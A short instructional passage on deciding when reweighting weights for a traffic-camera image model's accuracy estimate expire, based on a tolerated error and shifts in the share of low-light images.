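The expiry date is a judgement, but the tester can base it on how much error she will accept. Each percentage point of images that moves from clean to low light lowers model A's accuracy by 0.0025. If she accepts an error of 0.01 from outdated weights, the low-light share can rise from 8% to 12% before she has to update them. She can use the camera's exposure settings to compare this share each month with the same month of the previous year. The weights should expire at once if there are new street lamps, a different speed limit or longer operating hours, or if a camera is moved to another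 pole. They remain valid for a new version of the model, but the tester has to measure all the accuracies and the correction again.
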